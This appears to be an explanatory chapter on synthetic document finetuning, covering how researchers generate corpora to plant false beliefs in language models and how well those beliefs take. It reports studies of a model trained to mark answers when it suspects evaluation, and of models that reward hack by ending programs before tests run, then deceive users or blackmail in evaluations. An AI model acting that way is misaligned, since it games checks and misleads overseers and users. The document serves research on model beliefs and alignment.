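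Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in April 2025. AI safety researchers use it mainly to give models false beliefs for experiments, such as testing whether auditors can find out what a model has learned. When they write that a model "believes" a claim, they mostly mean that it behaves as if the claim were true.

### From a claim to a corpus

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used a typical version of the method. They wanted Qwen3.5-27B to learn about the X100 models of an invented company, Guild AI, which put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. The procedure has six steps:

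1. Write a "universe context", a description of a world in which the claim is true.
2. Extract key facts from the description. Donnelly and colleagues extracted 11.
3. List types of document that could mention each key fact. They generated 75 types per fact.
4. List ideas for specific documents of each type. With 40 ideas per type, this makes 11 × 75 × 40 = 33,000 ideas.
5. Have a language model write the documents. GPT-4.1 wrote up to ten for each idea, and the final corpus contains 164,470, or about five per idea.
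6. Fine-tune the model on the documents.

The corpus has about 90 million tokens, so the average document is around 550 tokens long.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives an example of how a key fact becomes a document. In its invented world, researchers have discovered that AI models that exploit loopholes in their scoring rules also tend to judge actions by their consequences. One document type for this fact is a science museum label, and one idea for that type is to introduce the discovery to visitors in a "History of AI Safety" wing. The finished label first describes a person shaking a fitness tracker on the couch to collect steps, then turns to AI.

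Researchers can also vary the documents more systematically. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, combined 18 document types with six registers, three lengths and four ways of treating the claim. A document could state the claim explicitly, assume it as background, mention it in passing or elaborate on it with supporting detail. They aimed for 500 documents per claim, drawn from the 1,296 possible combinations.

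As these four treatments show, synthetic documents differ from paraphrases mainly in that they can describe what follows from a fact without restating it. Every paraphrase of "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" has to convey that Pangolin answers in German, and Berglund and colleagues filtered their 300 sentences per chatbot to ensure this. A synthetic document could be a complaint from a customer who had to translate Pangolin's reply. To predict the complaint well, a model has to connect Pangolin with German, and then with the need to translate. Zhang and colleagues' passages about coloured cities required similar connections.

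### Forty thousand documents with more or less variety

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, directly tested whether varied documents work better than paraphrases. In their standard setup, they trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on 40,000 synthetic documents about one false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One such claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

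The diversity test kept the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. The lowest setting used only one prompt, and its documents were paraphrases of the universe context. More prompts meant more kinds of document and more ideas, with fewer documents for each.

They tested the resulting models with direct questions about the claim and with three measures of how well a model had integrated the claim with its other knowledge.

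| Measure | What the model has to do | Example for the baking claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Answer a question about the claim itself | Give the usual temperature for baking a cake |
| Downstream task | Complete a practical task to which the claim is relevant | Write code for a smart oven |
| Causal implication | Answer a question about a consequence, without any mention of the claim | Describe heat safety procedures in a commercial bakery |
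| Fermi estimate | Make a rough calculation whose result depends on the claim | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment |

The budget depends on the claim only indirectly. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a bakery that runs them at 450 °F should spend more on maintenance. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer better fitted the false claim or the truth.

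Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases answered the direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents. But more diverse documents led to substantially better results on the measures of integration. So enough paraphrases can make a false claim easy to recall, even when it contradicts what a model learned in pretraining, but varied documents make the model much more likely to apply the claim elsewhere.

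This agrees with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that the kind of training data matters more for using a fact than for stating it. They compared varied examples with copies of one statement, whereas even the least varied condition here had 40,000 rewordings, which should be more than enough for any single fact. The rewordings were of several paragraphs that included background and possible implications, so they had more content than the paraphrases in the chatbot study. Models trained on them still applied the claim less widely than those trained on more varied documents.

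Slocum and colleagues conclude that diverse documents "force broad integration" of the claim into what the model already knows. This is plausible, but the objection to adding inferences applies here too. More generation prompts produce documents on more subjects, and some may discuss bakery safety or oven maintenance.

The scoring also has a weakness, because Slocum and colleagues discard answers that the judge finds ambiguous. A model that doesn't mention a temperature when asked about bakeries therefore loses no points. The scores measure which version of the claim a model uses when it clearly uses one, but not how often it uses either version.

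Another of their experiments helps separate the effect of format from that of content. It compared the documents with plain expository text that reinforced the same claim but had no fictional author, setting or formatting. With the same number of training tokens, the documents worked better. Conversations between a user and an assistant worked about as well as documents, provided the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's messages.

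### How many documents a claim needs

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. The models typically came to treat the false claim as true somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens about a single claim. The 40,000 documents in their main experiments cost about $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with a cheaper model.

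These numbers are far higher than the five biographies that gave nearly perfect recall in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. This is probably because Slocum and colleagues' claims often contradict what the model has already learned, whereas the biography networks had learned nothing else about Anya Briar Forger. The most implausible claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, needed the most documents.

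Slocum and colleagues also compared repetition with variation. They kept the number of training steps fixed but used fewer different documents, so each was repeated more often. For the more plausible claims, they could use far fewer documents without weakening the belief. For the most implausible ones, repetition worked less well than variation. In one case, the share of the model's answers to open questions that fitted the false claim fell from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000, each used about 20 times.

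The 2,000 documents were already varied, so this result doesn't show what happens when a single sentence is repeated. It suggests that repetition does little harm once a model has seen a claim in enough different contexts, and that the number needed depends on how much of the model's existing knowledge contradicts the claim.

Making the documents look more trustworthy by attributing claims to well-known institutions, rather than to invented ones or to nobody, made no clear difference. It helped more to have a language model revise the documents to agree with the universe context and support the claim more directly. Varying how documents treat the claim is therefore useful, as long as the claim stays clear and consistent.

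### Beliefs that later training does not follow

The models in *Believe It or Not* usually defended their false beliefs, even when told that their training had included something false or when a second model argued against those beliefs over four turns. Belief in the inverse cube law was less robust. The model used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it.

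Jose and Stastny instead tested whether a belief affects what a model learns next. They started from a known problem with reinforcement learning. A model that learns to "reward hack", meaning to get a high score without doing the task, can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by deceiving its users. Telling the model in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable in this case can stop the bad behaviour from spreading, although the model still hacks.

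The researchers tested whether synthetic documents could give a model the same idea before reinforcement learning began. They generated about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that describe reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. After training on these documents and an equal number of ordinary ones, Llama 3.3 70B passed every belief test. It expressed the belief when asked directly, applied it in related tasks, defended it in debate and judged examples of its own reward hacking more favourably.

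Next, the model learned to reward hack on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong test cases, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Jose and Stastny then averaged ten scores of misaligned behaviour, such as how often the model deceives a user or helps with harmful requests. The table leaves out one of the ten, a blackmail scenario in which the documents alone had raised the score from about 0 to about 0.9.

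| | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic documents | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Synthetic documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

The documents made the problem worse. With all ten scores included, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five without. When the researchers instead put the idea in the training prompt of a model without documents, misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never learned to hack.

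A control experiment shows that synthetic documents can influence later learning. Jose and Stastny trained the same model on about 19,000 documents, including the museum label, that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences. After the model learned to reward hack through reinforcement learning, it appealed to consequences much more often when answering ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had this effect alone.

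Their explanation is that the documents can create a new association but can't easily override an old one. Pretraining has presumably linked reward hacking with bad behaviour, and 200 million tokens are very few compared with the hundreds of billions or trillions used in pretraining. They also suggest that the documents strengthened the old link. Zhang and colleagues' work on co-occurrence offers one way this could happen. A sample document describes a framework that treats reward hacking "not as a symptom of misalignment", which mentions the two ideas together while denying that they are connected. A model that had mainly learned which words appear together would link them more strongly after training on such a sentence.

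The control is inconclusive because the two sets of documents differ in subject and size as well as in whether they oppose an existing association. Jose and Stastny also used only one model and one set of programming problems, and they say a larger or more specific corpus might work better. Still, their result is a strong reason not to treat success on belief tests as proof that a model has fully absorbed a claim. Mehri and Schütze's distinction between active and inert facts supports the same caution.

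### A claim in the prompt under pushback

Building a separate corpus and doing a separate fine-tuning run for every claim is expensive. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model to treat any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt as true. In what they call prompt-conditioned training, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by its claim. They then tested the model on claims it had never trained on.

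The training documents didn't cover the new claims, but the model had learned from other claims how to treat them. On simple questions, it acted on a new claim without citing the prompt as its source 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. Adding more documents about each claim helped much less. In a smaller experiment with 40 training claims, going from 100 to 500 documents per claim raised the rate on harder questions only from 28% to 32%.

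Sutradhar and Roger compared this prompt-conditioned model with 25 others, each trained on 10,000 documents about one claim. It came close to the specialized models on causal implications and Fermi estimates, except for claims about events after the original model's training data ended.

The difference was clearer in a pushback test, in which a user asks whether a claim is accurate, then objects that it contradicts reliable sources, and finally insists that authoritative references state the opposite. A model passes only if it supports the claim in its first answer and after both objections. The prompt-conditioned model passed more often than the original model with the claim in its prompt, but less often than the models trained on 10,000 documents. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using a claim without citing the prompt narrowed this gap but didn't close it.

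Documents about the claim itself therefore seem to help a model in a way that practice with other claims does not. The size of this benefit is hard to judge from the pushback test alone, because the test counts a model as failing whether it rejects the claim at the start or gives in later. Scoring only the conversations in which the model initially agreed would show more clearly whether documents make a belief harder to dislodge.

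### Rewriting real documents

Most developers want a model to learn true facts from documents they already have. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li advised them to use a small auxiliary model to rewrite pretraining data, especially passages with important information that rarely appears.

Rewriting has become an established part of pretraining. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the technical reports on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 as examples of large-scale training on synthetic data. It also cites several studies of rephrased web text in which a larger rewriting model brought little or no benefit, including one from 2026 that found a one-billion-parameter model sufficient. This supports the advice to use a small model. But developers also rewrite web text for other reasons, such as improving its quality, so better results after rephrasing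 don't by themselves show that models recall rare facts better.

Han and colleagues studied recall of specific documents more directly. Their main source was 265 stories from QuaLITY, a reading comprehension test with 4,609 multiple-choice questions. They generated up to 700 million tokens from the stories, about 400 times the length of the originals, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. They compared four ways of generating the text:

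- Rephrasing, where a language model rewrites the story.
- EntiGraph, where it picks out people, places and other entities, then writes about how they are related.
- Active Reading, where it first invents strategies for studying the story, then rewrites the story by following them.
- Questions and answers, where each answer includes a short explanation.

For comparison, they used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt of a model that hasn't trained on the stories.

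With all four methods, accuracy levelled off as the amount of generated text grew, and even the best result was 4.6% below RAG in relative terms. Generating the text with a 70-billion-parameter model instead of an eight-billion-parameter one improved results by 4.5% on average for the three kinds of document, but barely improved them for the questions and answers. With the larger model, plain rephrasing was the least efficient document method and Active Reading the most efficient. Combining all three kinds of document was hardly better than using Active Reading alone.

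Combining documents with questions worked much better. Han and colleagues call this Synthetic Mixed Training, after Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed training. With equal amounts of Active Reading documents and questions, accuracy no longer levelled off. It rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, $N$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log N$$

"Log-linear" means that every doubling of the data adds the same amount to accuracy, $b \log 2$, so each further percentage point takes more data than the last. At 700 million tokens, the model reached 67.0%, compared with 65.3% for RAG.

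The questions seem to teach a model both how to answer questions about what it has learned and some of the facts themselves. Han and colleagues trained a model on documents about the QuaLITY stories together with questions about medical records. It did better on the stories than a model trained on the story documents alone, even though the medical questions had nothing to do with the stories. Similarly, the biography networks learned to answer questions about some people from questions about others. Questions about the stories themselves worked better still, so they must also have taught the model some of the facts. However, the comparison matched only the amount of text about the stories, so the model with medical questions trained on more text overall.

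The second improvement, Focal Rewriting, makes the documents cover more topics. Rephrasing and Active Reading vary the style of a story, but the generated documents tend to cover the same parts of it. EntiGraph covers more topics but in a more uniform style. Focal Rewriting adds a clause to the instruction that tells the model to focus on a particular question about the story. The documents become more varied in wording and meaning, and accuracy rises more steeply with the amount of data. The advantage appeared beyond 175 million tokens, about 100 times the length of the originals, perhaps because the generating model had not run out of new things to write about before then.

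The next table compares this final method with RAG on the stories, on medical records (LongHealth) and on company financial reports (FinanceBench).

| Test | Model | RAG | Synthetic training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaLITY | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuaLITY | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
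| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training beat RAG in five of the six cases, usually by a small margin, and combining the two was best in all six. These results are impressive for facts stored in the weights, but RAG supplied only eight short passages per question, so the results don't show that training beats putting the full document in the prompt.

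Larger models needed less synthetic text to match RAG. According to the fitted curves, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 would match it on the stories with about 102 times as much synthetic text as original text, while a 1.7-billion-parameter version would need 813 times as much.

Han and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they left out information such as the story's title and author or the company's name. A rewritten passage about "the captain" or "last year's revenue" is of little use if it doesn't identify the captain or company. Including this information is similar to repeating each person's full name in the biographies.

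### Errors and unintended information

A model that generates training text can make mistakes, and the model that trains on the text may learn them. Rewording a sentence leaves little room for mistakes, but a full document needs names, dates and figures that its key fact doesn't supply. For example, the key fact behind the museum label mentions only a strong correlation between exploiting loopholes and a style of ethical reasoning, while the label gives a correlation of 0.89 across 137 AI models and cites a 2027 study by researchers at Stanford and the University of Lagos. Such inventions do no harm in a fictional world, but if a document about a real medicine contained an invented figure, the model could learn it as fact.

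Revising the documents helps with some of these problems. Slocum and colleagues' early documents contradicted the universe context and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". One round of revision by a language model improved both the documents and the resulting beliefs, but a second round didn't help further and sometimes made things slightly worse. Sutradhar and Roger used an editing model to remove placeholders, hedging and references to the true version of each claim. Either procedure could miss a plausible detail that contradicts nothing else in the corpus.

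Generated documents can also convey information through their style. Slocum and colleagues found that the documents they generated used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. Models trained on these documents often revealed the false claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. The documents were not meant to teach the models that the claim was surprising, but the claim contradicted what the generating model had learned, and this affected its wording.

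Training on so much text about one subject also makes the model bring the subject up where it doesn't belong. After training on documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model might mention it in general advice on careers in health policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in ordinary web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag that didn't count towards the loss. The model could then learn to associate the subject with the tag instead of bringing it up everywhere. The final models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

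Sutradhar and Roger found that training models on 10,000 documents about a single false claim also made them worse at telling real things from fictional ones. They asked the models whether various things were real, including well-known fictions such as Hogwarts and names they had made up, such as the Ondari River. None of the questions concerned the false claim. Prompt-conditioned training largely avoided this damage.
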